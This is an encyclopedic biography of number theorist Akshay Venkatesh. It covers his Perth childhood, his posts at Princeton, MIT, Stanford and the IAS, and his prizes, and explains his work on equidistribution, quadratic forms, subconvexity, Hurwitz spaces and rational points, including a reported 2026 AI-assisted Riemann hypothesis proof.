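# Akshay Venkatesh: Career, Mathematics and Writing on AI

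## Studies, posts and prizes, from Perth to the Institute for Advanced Study

Akshay Venkatesh (born 1981) is an Australian mathematician who works in number theory, the study of whole numbers and of equations whose solutions must be whole numbers or fractions. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018, and since August of that year he has held a permanent chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, New Jersey. Much of his work applies other branches of mathematics to number theory, and colleagues know him for how many he has used.

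He also writes about how artificial intelligence may affect mathematics. The Fields Medal Symposium devotes each meeting to one medallist's work. When his turn came in 2022, Venkatesh said that there were already enough mathematics talks and proposed a meeting about technology instead, as Skuse recounts in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society then commissioned a special issue on AI's possible effects on mathematics. His essay *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025) followed. In July 2026, he and two other mathematicians discussed AI on stage at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, in a session recorded as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). His standing in that debate comes from his mathematics rather than from computing. He is also willing to describe in print how he thinks while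 doing mathematics. Mathematicians mostly discuss this in private, as he remarks in his 2025 essay.

### Perth

Venkatesh's family moved from New Delhi to Perth when he was two. Accounts of his childhood sometimes differ by a year on his age at particular events, but the birth date on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Akshay Venkatesh* page, 21 November 1981, resolves most of these differences. He was 11 when he won a bronze medal at the 1993 International Physics Olympiad in Williamsburg, Virginia, and 12 when he won another bronze at the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad in Hong Kong. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* shows that he scored 28 of the 42 points, with full marks on three of the six problems but only one point on the first, which is usually one of the easier ones.

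He has since become less enthusiastic about such contests. In *A Number Theorist Who Bridges Math and Time* (2018), a Quanta Magazine profile published the day he received the Fields Medal, he said that he valued the friendships he made there more than the "competitive sport". He added that he would not enjoy being a mathematician if olympiads were what mathematicians really did.

In 1995, aged 13, Venkatesh enrolled at the University of Western Australia as its youngest ever student. Cheryl Praeger, a professor of mathematics there, told Scimex that he went straight into second-year units. Over the summer he had written exam papers for first-year courses he had never taken, to show that he could skip them, and he asked for no credit. He once had her explain a research problem she had just discussed with a doctoral student, and she found that he could follow much of the detail. According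 to the University of Western Australia's *UWA maths prodigy wins international award*, he finished the four-year degree in three years with first-class honours and graduated in March 1998, at 16.

He left Australia because he was interested in number theory and few people there worked on it, as he explained in a video that Gilpin (2018) quotes in *IAS Professor Venkatesh Wins Fields Medal For "Profound Contributions" in Mathematics*. *Australian mathematician wins Fields Medal*, from the Australian Academy of Science, mentions a Hackett Scholarship from his university, which helped him go to Princeton University in 1998.

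### Princeton, and doubts about staying

Venkatesh's doctoral adviser was the number theorist Peter Sarnak. When Venkatesh first asked him for something to read, Sarnak gave him a book on the representation theory of semisimple groups, much harder than what first-year students usually read, and expected him back soon for something simpler. Venkatesh returned a month later and explained the book to him. Venkatesh's thesis, "Limiting forms of the trace formula", dates from 2002. A trace formula is an identity that equates two descriptions of a symmetric space, one by the frequencies at which it can vibrate and the other by its geometry. Number theorists use it to replace a hard question about one side with an easier question about the other.

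By his own account, he was unhappy during these years. He had assumed that being a mathematician meant learning material quickly and solving problems fast, and at Princeton he met many people who did both as well as he did. Research also lacked the clear endpoints of schoolwork. He thought his dissertation was mediocre, and it bothered him that Sarnak had suggested one of its key ideas, although, as Quanta Magazine points out, that is common in doctoral work. He began looking for a way out, and one summer took a job at his uncle's machine-learning startup to have something to fall back on.

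The profile describes that summer's job only as a fallback and gives no evidence that it led to his later writing on AI. Some twenty years passed between the job and the 2022 symposium.

An unexpected offer of a C.L.E. Moore instructorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a sought-after first post for new PhDs, kept him in mathematics. He inferred that Sarnak had written him a glowing letter and could not see why. He asked his friend Jordan Ellenberg, also a mathematician, who answered, "Sometimes, people see things in you that you don't see." The two then chose a problem of their own, on counting certain number systems, and improved a bound that had not changed for decades. Venkatesh called that project "psychologically very important" because this time nobody had given him the idea.

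His objection to the genius stereotype grows out of these years. He told Quanta Magazine that it "doesn't capture all the different kinds of ways people contribute to mathematics". His own record up to the age of 16 fits the stereotype almost perfectly, and he joked that he would pay the reporter to leave it out. But that record was a poor guide to his later strengths. He said his ideas tend to develop over years, as he returns to old thoughts with what he has read since. When research went badly at Princeton, he would open a textbook on a distant topic for consolation, with no plan in mind, and that reading later let him see connections that specialists had missed. Early on he worked on established problems, partly to impress people, and found it vaguely unsatisfying. By 2018 he preferred to pursue things that did not quite make sense.

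Venkatesh criticizes the idea of the prodigy for what it leaves out and whom it discourages. One can fairly object that he is an odd person to make this criticism, since he started university at 13, but he nearly left mathematics himself and can speak about the discouragement from experience.

### From MIT to Stanford and back to Princeton

Venkatesh's curriculum vitae, *Vita* (2018), is the best guide to the dates. He was at MIT from 2002 to 2004 and held a Clay Research Fellowship from 2004 to 2006. The Clay Mathematics Institute's page *Akshay Venkatesh* records his early interest in how points are distributed over symmetric spaces. He was a visiting member of the Courant Institute, New York University's mathematics institute, in 2004-05, and a tenured associate professor there from 2005, when he was 23, until 2008. He spent 2005-06 as a member of the Institute for Advanced Study, his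 first stay there. In September 2008 he became a full professor at Stanford University, where he stayed for a decade.

Venkatesh spent 2017-18 at the Institute as a Distinguished Visiting Professor, on leave from Stanford, and led a year-long program on locally symmetric spaces, a family of highly symmetric shapes that matter in number theory. In May 2018 the Institute announced that he would join its permanent faculty, and he did so on 15 August 2018, two weeks after the Fields Medal. The similar names of these two appointments almost certainly explain why the Royal Society's *Professor Akshay Venkatesh FRS* gives 2017 as the year he became a professor there, while the curriculum vitae and the Institute's pages give 2018. He is now the Robert & Luisa Fernholz Professor in the School of Mathematics.

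*Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS' Unique Research Environment* (Hersh, 2026) reports how David Nirenberg, the Institute's director, distinguishes its posts. Members pursue their own research, distinguished visiting professors can lead a group working on a particular problem, and the permanent faculty shape the direction of the whole school. None of them has students to teach or a curriculum to maintain. This suits Venkatesh, who says he needs long unbroken stretches of time and an office big enough to pace in.

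### Prizes and academies

Venkatesh won four prizes before the Fields Medal. He received the Salem Prize in 2007, at 25. It goes to young researchers for outstanding work in analysis, the part of mathematics that grew out of calculus, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Salem Prize 2026* (2026). Many of its winners have gone on to win a Fields Medal. In 2008 he won the SASTRA Ramanujan Prize. According to the University of Florida's *SASTRA Ramanujan Prize*, it is worth $10,000 and rewards young mathematicians in areas that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan influenced. The age limit is 32 because Ramanujan died at that age.

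Venkatesh won the Infosys Prize in Mathematical Sciences, an Indian award, in 2016 for wide-ranging and foundational work in number theory. In its citation, which appears in the Infosys Prize's *Akshay Venkatesh*, the jury praises the unexpected guiding ideas in his work and his technical skill in carrying them out. In 2017 he received the Ostrowski Prize, awarded every two years for outstanding achievements in pure mathematics and the foundations of numerical mathematics. His curriculum vitae dates both prizes a year later, perhaps because it uses the dates of the ceremonies.

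Since the medal, most of his honours have been elections to learned societies. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, made him a Fellow in 2019. That August he returned to Perth to receive an honorary Doctor of Letters from the University of Western Australia (*UWA awards honorary doctorate to youngest student*). The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in May 2023 (IPAM, *National Academy of Sciences Elects New Members in 2023*, 2023), and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences did so in 2024 (American Academy of Arts & Sciences, *Akshay Venkatesh*). He is also in the American Mathematical Society's 2025 class of Fellows, who are chosen for outstanding work in creating, explaining or applying mathematics.

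### The Fields Medal and its citation

The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years, at its Congress, to mathematicians under 40. The medal recognizes both existing work and "the promise of future achievement", a phrase quoted in Princeton University's *Princeton alumni awarded three of four 2026 Fields Medals in math* (2026). It comes with 15,000 Canadian dollars. Venkatesh received his in Rio de Janeiro on 1 August 2018, when he was 36. He was one of four winners that year and the second Australian to win, after Terence Tao.

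The short form of the International Mathematical Union's *Venkatesh Citation* honours him for combining analytic number theory, homogeneous dynamics, topology and representation theory, and so settling old problems, in particular about whether arithmetic objects spread out evenly.

Analytic number theory uses the methods of calculus to study whole numbers, often to count things such as the primes below a million or the ways of writing a number as a sum of three squares.

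Representation theory studies symmetries by turning them into matrices (rectangular arrays of numbers) that act on vector spaces. For example, a quarter turn of the plane becomes the two-by-two matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which mathematicians can then study using algebra.

Homogeneous dynamics is the study of how points move in highly symmetric spaces. The standard example is the space of all lattices, which are regular grids of dots. Each point in this space represents an entire grid, and moving the point means stretching or shearing that grid.

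Topology studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of its holes.

The even spreading in the citation is called equidistribution. A growing set of points is equidistributed if, in the long run, each region's share of the points matches its share of the area, so a region with a tenth of the area ends up with about a tenth of the points. The points here come from arithmetic, for instance from the whole-number solutions of an equation, and nothing in their definition makes it obvious that they should avoid clumping.

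The longer version of the citation adds arithmetic geometry, which looks for whole-number and fractional solutions of equations by studying the shapes they define. It then lists five achievements, each with at least one named co-author, seven people in all. This shared credit is consistent with Venkatesh's mixed feelings about prizes. He told Quanta Magazine that they tend to reinforce the myth of the lone genius, and that he had probably had more than his fair share.

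The Union also said that most mathematicians either solve problems or build theories and that Venkatesh does both, a remark quoted in Princeton University's *Princeton alumnus Venkatesh wins Fields Medal in mathematics* (2018). Venkatesh was less sure that he fitted the usual pattern for Fields medallists. He said the medal often goes to someone who has solved a big, well-known problem, while much of his recent work, and the work he felt happiest about, consisted of conjectures, of which he had so far proved only a small part.

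## Even distribution, quadratic forms and L-functions, 2002 to 2011

The old problems about even distribution that the Fields citation mentions begin with sums of three squares, or solutions of x² + y² + z² = n in whole numbers, possibly negative or zero. There are no solutions for n = 7, because a square leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, and no three of these add up to a number with remainder 7. For n = 14 there are 48 solutions, because 1 + 4 + 9 is the only way to write 14 as a sum of three squares, apart from order, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 allow six orders and eight choices of sign. For n = 101 there are 168 solutions, with 24 from the triple (10, 1, 0) and 48 each from (9, 4, 2), (8, 6, 1) and (7, 6, 4).

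Each solution is a point in space at distance √n from the origin. Dividing its coordinates by √n moves it onto the sphere of radius 1. The question is whether the resulting points become equidistributed on the sphere as n grows. They do not if n runs through the powers of 4, because each power of 4 has only six solutions, all on the axes.

The Soviet number theorist Yuri Linnik proved equidistribution for many n using what he called the "ergodic method". He stepped from one solution to another and studied the long-run behaviour of the steps. The steps come from the class group, a finite group that measures how far unique factorization fails in a number system. Gauss had shown that if n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and no square above 1 divides it, the number of solutions is 12 times the size of the class group belonging to √−n. For n = 101 there are 168 solutions, so the group has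 14 elements. Ellenberg and Venkatesh, in *Local-global principles for representations of quadratic forms*, describe how the group also moves the solutions around. Rotations of the cube sort the 168 solutions into seven sets of 24, and the class group can move any set to any other.

Linnik's steps use a fixed prime p that splits into two factors in the number system of √−n, so his theorem needs a condition on n. If p = 3, for example, n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, as 14 and 101 do. In 1988 William Duke removed the condition with a quite different method, building on a breakthrough by Henryk Iwaniec in analytic number theory.

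### Ideal classes of cubic fields

Linnik had also tried to treat cubic fields, the number systems that come from adding a root of a cubic polynomial to the fractions, but he could prove comparatively little. Venkatesh began working on the problem with Manfred Einsiedler, Elon Lindenstrauss and Philippe Michel at a workshop in Palo Alto in June 2004. Their paper *Distribution of periodic torus orbits and Duke's theorem for cubic fields* (2007) settled it for totally real fields, those whose polynomial has three real roots. According to the acknowledgements, the Institute for Advanced Study hosted Venkatesh in 2005-06.

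Their theorem concerns ideals, which are sets of numbers in the system that are closed under addition and under multiplication by any number in the system. Two ideals belong to the same class if one is a multiple of the other, and these classes make up the class group.

An ideal class corresponds to an orbit in the space of lattices. For example, the polynomial x³ − 3x + 1 has roots of about 1.532, 0.347 and −1.879. If θ is a root, every number in the field it generates has the form a + bθ + cθ², where a, b and c are fractions. Substituting each of the three roots for θ gives three real numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. An ideal becomes a lattice of such points, which one can scale to a standard volume. Multiplying the ideal by a number from the field stretches each axis separately and may flip some of them. An ideal class therefore gives a family of lattices that differ by such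 stretches, and this family is an orbit of the group of diagonal matrices.

The orbit closes up because of units, which are numbers in the system whose inverses also lie in it. Here θ is a unit, since θ(3 − θ²) = 1. Multiplying an ideal by θ gives back the same ideal, so stretching the axes by 1.532, 0.347 and −1.879 returns the lattice to itself. A totally real cubic field has two independent units, so the orbit closes up in two directions and forms a two-dimensional surface, like that of a doughnut, in an eight-dimensional space.

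Einsiedler and colleagues proved that the closed orbits from all the ideal classes of such a field, taken together, become equidistributed in the space of lattices as the field's discriminant (a whole number that measures its complexity) tends to infinity. The total area of these orbits grows roughly as the square root of the discriminant. The theorem does not cover single orbits, but the four conjectured that a single orbit also spreads evenly if its area exceeds some fixed positive power of the discriminant, however small the power.

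The usual way to prove equidistribution is to show, for a set of test functions, that the average of each over the orbits approaches its average over the whole space. This works for quadratic fields because each average over the orbits is controlled by an L-function that number theorists can bound. For cubic fields, the four did not expect most test functions to have a link to L-functions.

One family of test functions does have a link to L-functions. Each function in the family counts the points of a lattice, other than the origin, that lie in a chosen small region of three-dimensional space. A formula that goes back to Erich Hecke expresses the average of this count over the orbits in terms of the field's Dedekind zeta function, an L-function defined by a sum over all the ideals of the field. A good enough bound on the zeta function shows that the average count approaches the volume of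 the region, as it should if the orbits spread evenly.

This is far from a full proof of even distribution, but it rules out two ways it could fail. The orbits cannot drift off to infinity, towards lattices with ever shorter vectors. They also cannot concentrate too heavily in small regions, because in the limit a ball of small radius ε holds a share of at most about ε³, whereas a limit concentrated on one closed surface would put about ε² there.

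The rest of the proof uses dynamics. Einsiedler, Anatole Katok and Lindenstrauss had classified the distributions that all the diagonal stretches preserve and that have positive entropy, which means roughly that the motion keeps producing unpredictability. For lattices in three dimensions, the only such distribution is the even one. Their theorem could not exclude limits with zero entropy, such as a single closed orbit, but the ε³ bound does. Einsiedler and colleagues wrote that they knew no proof by analysis alone or by dynamics alone.

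The result can also be stated in terms of the 3 × 3 matrices of whole numbers whose characteristic polynomial is a given cubic with three real roots. Each such matrix determines three lines in space, the directions of its eigenvectors. As the discriminant of the polynomial grows, these triples of lines spread evenly over all possible triples. If the polynomial has only one real root, as x³ − d does, the proof still needs a condition at a fixed prime, much like Linnik's. The four called removing this condition a "very interesting and fundamental question".

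### Quadratic forms inside quadratic forms

A quadratic form is an expression in which every term has degree two, such as x² + y² + z². A form Q represents another form q if replacing Q's variables with whole-number combinations of q's variables turns Q into q. For example, setting x = s, y = t and z = s + t turns x² + y² + z² into 2s² + 2st + 2t². Representing a number is the case where q has one variable.

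The number 7 is not a sum of three squares because of an obstruction modulo 8. A local-global principle states that such obstructions are the only ones, so Q represents q in whole numbers if it does so over the real numbers and modulo every prime power. This can fail for small values. The form x² + 2y² + 5z² + 5w² takes every positive whole value except 15, even though there is no obstruction to 15 modulo any prime power. The realistic aim is therefore a theorem for forms q whose minimum, the smallest nonzero value they take, is large.

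Let Q have n variables and q have m, and suppose that Q takes only positive values away from zero. In the 1970s John Hsia, Yoshiyuki Kitaoka and Martin Kneser proved the principle for n ≥ 2m + 3. Ellenberg and Venkatesh proved it for n ≥ m + 5, assuming also that no square greater than 1 divides the discriminant of q. Under a further condition at a fixed prime, n ≥ m + 3 is enough. Their preprint had m + 7 in place of m + 5, but Rainer Schulze-Pillot credits them with n ≥ m + 5 in *Local conditions for global representations of quadratic forms* (2008).

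| Variables in q (m) | Hsia, Kitaoka and Kneser (2m + 3) | Ellenberg and Venkatesh (m + 5) | With the condition at a prime (m + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 | 15 | 13 |

Without the extra condition, the new theorem needs fewer variables than the old one only when m is at least 3. Its advantage then grows with m, because the old theorem needs roughly 2m variables, while the new one needs m plus a constant.

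The proof starts with a classical theorem of Hasse and Minkowski, which gives a representation of q by Q with fractional coefficients, whose denominators must then be removed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh change this representation by applying rotations that preserve Q. They allow only rotations whose denominators are powers of one prime p, and translate the question into dynamics on a p-adic counterpart of the space of lattices. This space has a region for Q and one for each of the finitely many forms that are equivalent to Q modulo every number but not over the whole numbers. The form q gives an orbit in this space, and if the orbit enters Q's region, then Q represents q.

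Moving along the orbit means rotating the n − m dimensions that q leaves free. If there are enough of these dimensions, a p-adic version of Marina Ratner's theorems on such motions shows that all but finitely many orbits spread widely enough to reach every region. Ellenberg and Venkatesh found it striking that ergodic theory could produce an exact whole-number solution, since earlier applications had given solutions to inequalities. They wrote that the deep ingredient in the dynamics was the classification by Ratner and by Gregory Margulis and George Tomanov.

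Kim, Wieser and Yang (2025), in *Representations of binary forms by quaternary quadratic forms*, call the theorem a "dramatic breakthrough". However, its proof gives no way to compute how large the minimum of q must be. Einsiedler, Lindenstrauss, Amir Mohammadi and Andreas Wieser largely fixed this in *Effective equidistribution of semisimple adelic periods and representations of quadratic forms* (2025). For n ≥ m + 3, their result requires only that the minimum exceed a constant times a fixed power of Q's discriminant. It covers primitive representations, which use every whole-number point of the plane or space they span.

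Ratner's theorems no longer apply when n = m + 2, because all rotations of a plane commute. Sums of three squares are one such case, with n = 3 and m = 1, where Duke and Schulze-Pillot had used analytic number theory. Kim and colleagues have now proved a version for n = 4 and m = 2, with conditions at two primes.

### Bounding L-functions through orbits

An L-function is a product with one factor for each prime. For the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), the factor at p is 1/(1 − p^(−s)). For an L-function of degree d, the factor at p is a product of d terms of the form 1/(1 − α(p)p^(−s)), where the numbers α(p) come from the arithmetic object attached to the L-function. The product over all primes converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the L-functions here extend to other complex values of s. A functional equation relates the value at s to the value at 1 − s.

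That equation contains a whole number, the conductor, which measures the complexity of the arithmetic object. For a Dedekind zeta function, it is the size of the field's discriminant. Number theorists often combine this number with the height of s, its imaginary part, to get a single quantity C, also called the conductor. For ζ at 1/2 + it, C is roughly t.

The values that matter most lie on the line with real part 1/2. Just to the right of real part 1, the product keeps the function below C^ε, up to a constant, for any positive ε. Just to the left of real part 0, the functional equation turns this into a bound of about C^(1/2+ε). The Phragmén–Lindelöf principle from complex analysis interpolates between the two exponents and gives C^(1/4+ε) halfway between, which is called the convexity bound. A subconvexity bound lowers the exponent to 1/4−δ for some fixed δ above zero. For zeta at height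 t = 10^12, ignoring constants and small factors, the convexity bound is t^(1/4) = 1,000, while Hermann Weyl's method from the 1920s gives t^(1/6) = 100.

Even a tiny δ can be enough to prove equidistribution. For closed orbits from quadratic fields of discriminant D, a formula of Jean-Loup Waldspurger expresses the square of a test function's average as a product of L-values divided by D^(1/2). The L-value that varies with the field has conductor about D². The convexity bound is therefore about D^(1/2), which cancels the denominator and leaves a bound that doesn't shrink as D grows. Any subconvexity bound leaves a negative power of D, so the average tends to zero.

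Venkatesh reversed this argument in "Sparse equidistribution problems, period bounds, and subconvexity", posted in 2005. If an L-value is essentially the square of an integral over an orbit, then knowing how evenly the orbit spreads should help bound the L-value. The function f inside the integral is an automorphic form, a kind of wave on a highly symmetric space. He replaces f with a weighted sum of shifted copies, chosen so that the sum is a known multiple of f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the integral is at most the integral of the square. Because the orbit spreads evenly, he can replace this last integral with one over the whole space, with a small error. There the shifted copies are almost uncorrelated, so most of the cross terms nearly vanish and the total is small.

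Amplification, which weights a sum so that the wanted term stands out, is an older technique. According to Han Wu's *Explicit Burgess-like subconvex bounds for GL₂ × GL₁* (2017), Venkatesh and Michel's innovation was to get cancellation from the equidistribution of orbits, where earlier work had used estimates for special exponential sums.

In *The subconvexity problem for GL₂*, a 2009 preprint published in 2010, Michel and Venkatesh applied the method to two large families of L-functions, GL(1) and GL(2), named after the groups of invertible 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 matrices. The GL(1) family contains zeta and the Dirichlet L-functions, in which α(p) depends only on the remainder when p is divided by a fixed number. The GL(2) family contains the L-functions of modular forms and elliptic curves. Michel and Venkatesh proved a subconvexity bound for every L-function in both families over any fixed number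 field, with one δ that works whether the conductor grows through the height or through the arithmetic. Previous authors had handled many of these cases separately.

They also bounded L-functions built from a pair of GL(2) forms when one form stays fixed and the other varies. In *Subconvex equidistribution of cusp forms* (2017), Paul Nelson calls this a "capstone" of two decades of progress. He credits as a crucial step Michel's earlier observation that the problem for pairs reduces to one in which a GL(1) character varies instead of the second form.

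### What the Riemann hypothesis proof overtakes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of zeta with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The proof also covers all Dirichlet L-functions. It came as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the full version and a later version of about 76,000 lines both passed all his checks.

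For these functions, the proof implies a bound of C^ε for every positive ε. This bound is stronger than the convexity bound and Weyl's bound for zeta, and than Michel and Venkatesh's GL(1) bounds over the rational numbers.

Results for larger number fields are still changing. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the proof on 29 November to the Dedekind zeta functions of all totally real fields and of a related class, the CM fields. Lean has checked the deduction, which assumes three published theorems. A weaker result holds for every other number field. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) first excluded zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. A revised version lowered that bound to 1 − 1/32, according to *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026).

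Even this weaker result gives a subconvexity bound. With no zeros to the right of 31/32, the function stays below C^ε there, and interpolating from that line instead of from 1 lowers the exponent from 16/64 to 15/64. Einsiedler and colleagues had shown that the analogue of the cubic theorem in any prime degree would follow from a subconvexity bound for Dedekind zeta functions of that degree. Such bounds now exist, so equidistribution should hold for totally real fields of degree 5, 7, 11 and so on, though this is an inference from the separate results. The dynamical half of the argument is still needed, because no bound on L-functions covers the other test functions.

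The November proof also helps with sums of three squares and related quadratic forms. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the number from which the local-global principle holds for forms in three variables, because Dirichlet L-functions might have zeros very close to 1, called Landau–Siegel zeros. The proof rules out these zeros.

It does not cover GL(2) L-functions in general, so Michel and Venkatesh's theorem is still needed for those of modular forms and elliptic curves. Mathematicians are still working on subconvexity beyond that theorem, as in *The subconvexity problem for symmetric square L-functions in level aspect* (2026).

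## Topology, rational points and Langlands duality, 2009 to the present

Until about 2009, most of Venkatesh's theorems rested on estimates, such as showing that an error shrinks or that an L-function stays below some power of its conductor. After that he increasingly looked for the structure behind arithmetic facts, and he often found it in topology. He also continued his earlier work in analysis, including a long paper with Paul Nelson on the orbit method, published in Acta Mathematica in 2021.

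### Class groups and Hurwitz spaces

The class group of a number field measures how far unique factorization fails, and its size is called the class number. The class number is 2 for the field of √−5, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and 3 for the field of √−23.

The number 3 seems to divide more than a third of the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields, those generated by the square root of a negative number, though one might expect it to divide about a third. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed a rule that would account for this. For an odd prime ℓ, the rule considers only the part of the class group whose size is a power of ℓ. It predicts that a given group A appears as this part with a frequency inversely proportional to its number of automorphisms, the rearrangements of A that preserve addition. The cyclic group of order 9 has 6 automorphisms, while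 the product of two cyclic groups of order 3 has 48, so the cyclic group should appear eight times as often. For ℓ = 3, the trivial group should appear with frequency (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/27)…, or about 56%, so the other 44% of fields should have class number divisible by 3.

*Homological stability for Hurwitz spaces and the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture over function fields* (2009), by Ellenberg, Venkatesh and Westerland, studied a version of this prediction for function fields. (Its introduction mistakenly gives 44% as the proportion of class numbers not divisible by 3. The paper's own theorem gives 56%.) In this version, polynomials in t with coefficients in a finite field of q elements replace the whole numbers, and the square root of a polynomial f of odd degree n with no repeated factor replaces √−5.

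The prediction is equivalent to saying that, for every A, the class group has on average one surjection to A, meaning a map that preserves addition and reaches every element of A. Each surjection corresponds to a covering of the line, a curve that lies over the line in several sheets and branches at the roots of f. If A has three elements, the covering has the six symmetries of a triangle, and a loop around a root permutes the sheets by one of the three reflections.

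The points of a Hurwitz space are such coverings. Over the complex numbers, a covering is described by n places in the plane and a reflection for each. When two places swap positions, their reflections change by a fixed rule. Randal-Williams explains in *Homology of Hurwitz spaces and the Cohen–Lenstra heuristic for function fields* (2019) that, over the finite field, the total number of surjections is twice the number of points of the Hurwitz space. There are 2(qⁿ − qⁿ⁻¹) fields of degree n, so the average is close to 1 if the Hurwitz space has about qⁿ points.

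The Grothendieck–Lefschetz formula computes the number of points from homology, the vector spaces that record a shape's holes in each dimension. Randal-Williams illustrates it with squarefree polynomials of degree n and leading coefficient 1. Over the complex numbers, each one corresponds to a set of n distinct points in the plane. The space of all such sets has homology of dimension 1 in degrees 0 and 1, and zero in higher degrees. Those two degrees give the two terms of qⁿ − qⁿ⁻¹, the number of these polynomials over a field with q elements. For q = 3 and n = 2 the count is 6, because three of the nine quadratics are squares.

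Nobody knew the homology of the relevant Hurwitz spaces in 2009, but a bound on its dimension was enough to estimate the number of points. By a theorem of Pierre Deligne, degree i contributes at most its dimension times q^(n−i/2). If that dimension is at most Cⁱ for every n, the count differs from qⁿ by at most qⁿ/(√q/C − 1), which is about 1% of qⁿ when C is 10 and q is near a million. No such C exists if the dimensions keep growing with n. Ellenberg and colleagues ruled this out by proving that there are constants A, B and D such that the dimension in degree i is the same for n and n + D whenever n ≥ Ai + B. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had explored the consequences of the guess "about qⁿ points" in 2005, when, according to the later paper, they "had no idea that the guess might under some circumstances be correct".

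It follows that the proportions approach the Cohen–Lenstra values as q grows, provided q − 1 is not divisible by ℓ. For a single large q, the theorem shows only that the proportion stays near the predicted value, not that it converges as n increases. The three authors announced further results in a sequel with the same title (2012), but Randal-Williams found a serious error in it. On his list of papers, Venkatesh acknowledges the gap and says that they do not intend to write a new version.

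In *The Cohen–Lenstra moments over function fields* (2024), Landesman and Levy resolved the error. They proved that, in each degree, every component of these Hurwitz spaces has the same homology as the space of n distinct points in the plane once n is large enough. The average number of surjections to A therefore tends to exactly 1 for each fixed q above a bound that depends on A, as long as |A| shares no prime factor with q(q − 1). This does not prove the full heuristics, because the distribution depends on all groups A and the result covers only sufficiently small ones for any given q. *Homological stability for Hurwitz spaces and applications* (2025) extends the approach to more general Hurwitz spaces and to Malle's conjecture, which predicts how many fields have a given symmetry group.

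*Optimal homological stability* (Ma, 2026) bounds how fast these averages converge. For cyclic A, the error is at most about N^(−1/10), where N = qⁿ, and for the cyclic group of order 7 a computer calculation improves this to N^(−1/4). Ma's method turns a finite computation of homology into a bound for all n, and longer computations bring the range of stability it proves as close as one likes to the true range. Much less is known over the ordinary fractions. When Landesman and Levy wrote, the only A of odd order whose average was known was the group of order 3, which Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had computed in 1971.

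### The same numbers in several degrees

The lattices in five dimensions form a 14-dimensional space if lattices that differ by a rotation or scaling are treated as the same. This space can also be built from the arithmetic group of 5 × 5 integer matrices with determinant 1. For each prime p there are Hecke operators, one of which replaces a lattice by its sublattices of index p. These operators act on the cohomology of the space (the dual of its homology). If every Hecke operator multiplies a cohomology class by a number, these numbers form a list, with one or more for each prime. The list contains arithmetic information, and in simpler cases it determines how many solutions an equation has modulo p.

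The same list appears in more than one degree, which is puzzling. For this space and its finite coverings, a typical list appears once in degree 6, twice in degree 7 and once in degree 8. The representation theory of real matrices explains this pattern and provides maps between the degrees. But these maps have complex coefficients, and their construction does not relate them to the classes with fractional coefficients, which contain the arithmetic information.

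The closed orbits of totally real cubic fields show the same pattern, and here the reason is clear. Each orbit is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, and its cohomology has dimensions 1, 2 and 1. Its two loops come from the field's two fundamental units, so all the higher cohomology can be built from the units.

Prasanna and Venkatesh (2016), in *Automorphic cohomology, motivic cohomology, and the adjoint L-function*, conjecture that something similar happens in general. They replace the units with a motivic cohomology group, which is defined using algebraic geometry. The units of a number field are the simplest example of such a group. Each list should have a group of this kind attached to it, of dimension 2 in the five-dimensional case. Elements of the group's dual should act on the cohomology of the lattice space, raising the degree by one and sending fractional classes to fractional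 classes.

The complex maps are known to exist, but their compatibility with rational coefficients is a conjecture. The evidence for it is good, but it comes from separate cases and most of it is conditional. Even the expected size of the motivic group depends on conjectures of Alexander Beilinson. Prasanna and Venkatesh's evidence comes mainly from integrals of automorphic forms, which have the values that the proposed action requires if Beilinson's conjectures and some related ones hold. A p-adic version uses what Venkatesh calls derived Hecke operators, which move classes from one degree to another. With Henri Darmon, Michael Harris and Victor Rotger, he proved a version of the conjecture for one family of modular forms, the dihedral forms of weight one, where the acting element comes from an actual unit. *Motivic action for Siegel modular forms* (2023) extends the idea to another class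 of automorphic forms.

### Finitely many rational points

The circle x² + y² = 1 has infinitely many points with rational coordinates, such as (3/5, 4/5), but the curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 has only four: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two curves differ in genus, the number of holes in the surface formed by the complex solutions, which is 0 for the circle and 3 for the quartic curve. Louis Mordell conjectured in 1922 that a curve of genus at least 2 has only finitely many rational points, and Gerd Faltings proved it in 1983. *Diophantine problems and p-adic period mappings* (Lawrence and Venkatesh, 2018) gave a new proof in July 2018, a few weeks before Venkatesh received the Fields Medal.

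They first attach to each point P of the curve a variety X_P, a shape whose defining equations vary with P. For curves of genus at least 2, they use a construction of Kunihiko Kodaira and Aleksei Parshin, which builds X_P from coverings of the curve that branch only at P.

If P is rational, the equations of X_P have rational coefficients, so the Galois group, the group of symmetries of the algebraic numbers, acts on the cohomology of X_P by matrices. This action is called a Galois representation. X_P stays smooth when one reduces its equations modulo any prime outside a finite set that does not depend on P. Faltings had shown that only finitely many semisimple representations, those that split completely into irreducible pieces, can arise under these conditions. Setting aside the other representations for now, it is therefore enough to show that only finitely many points share each representation.

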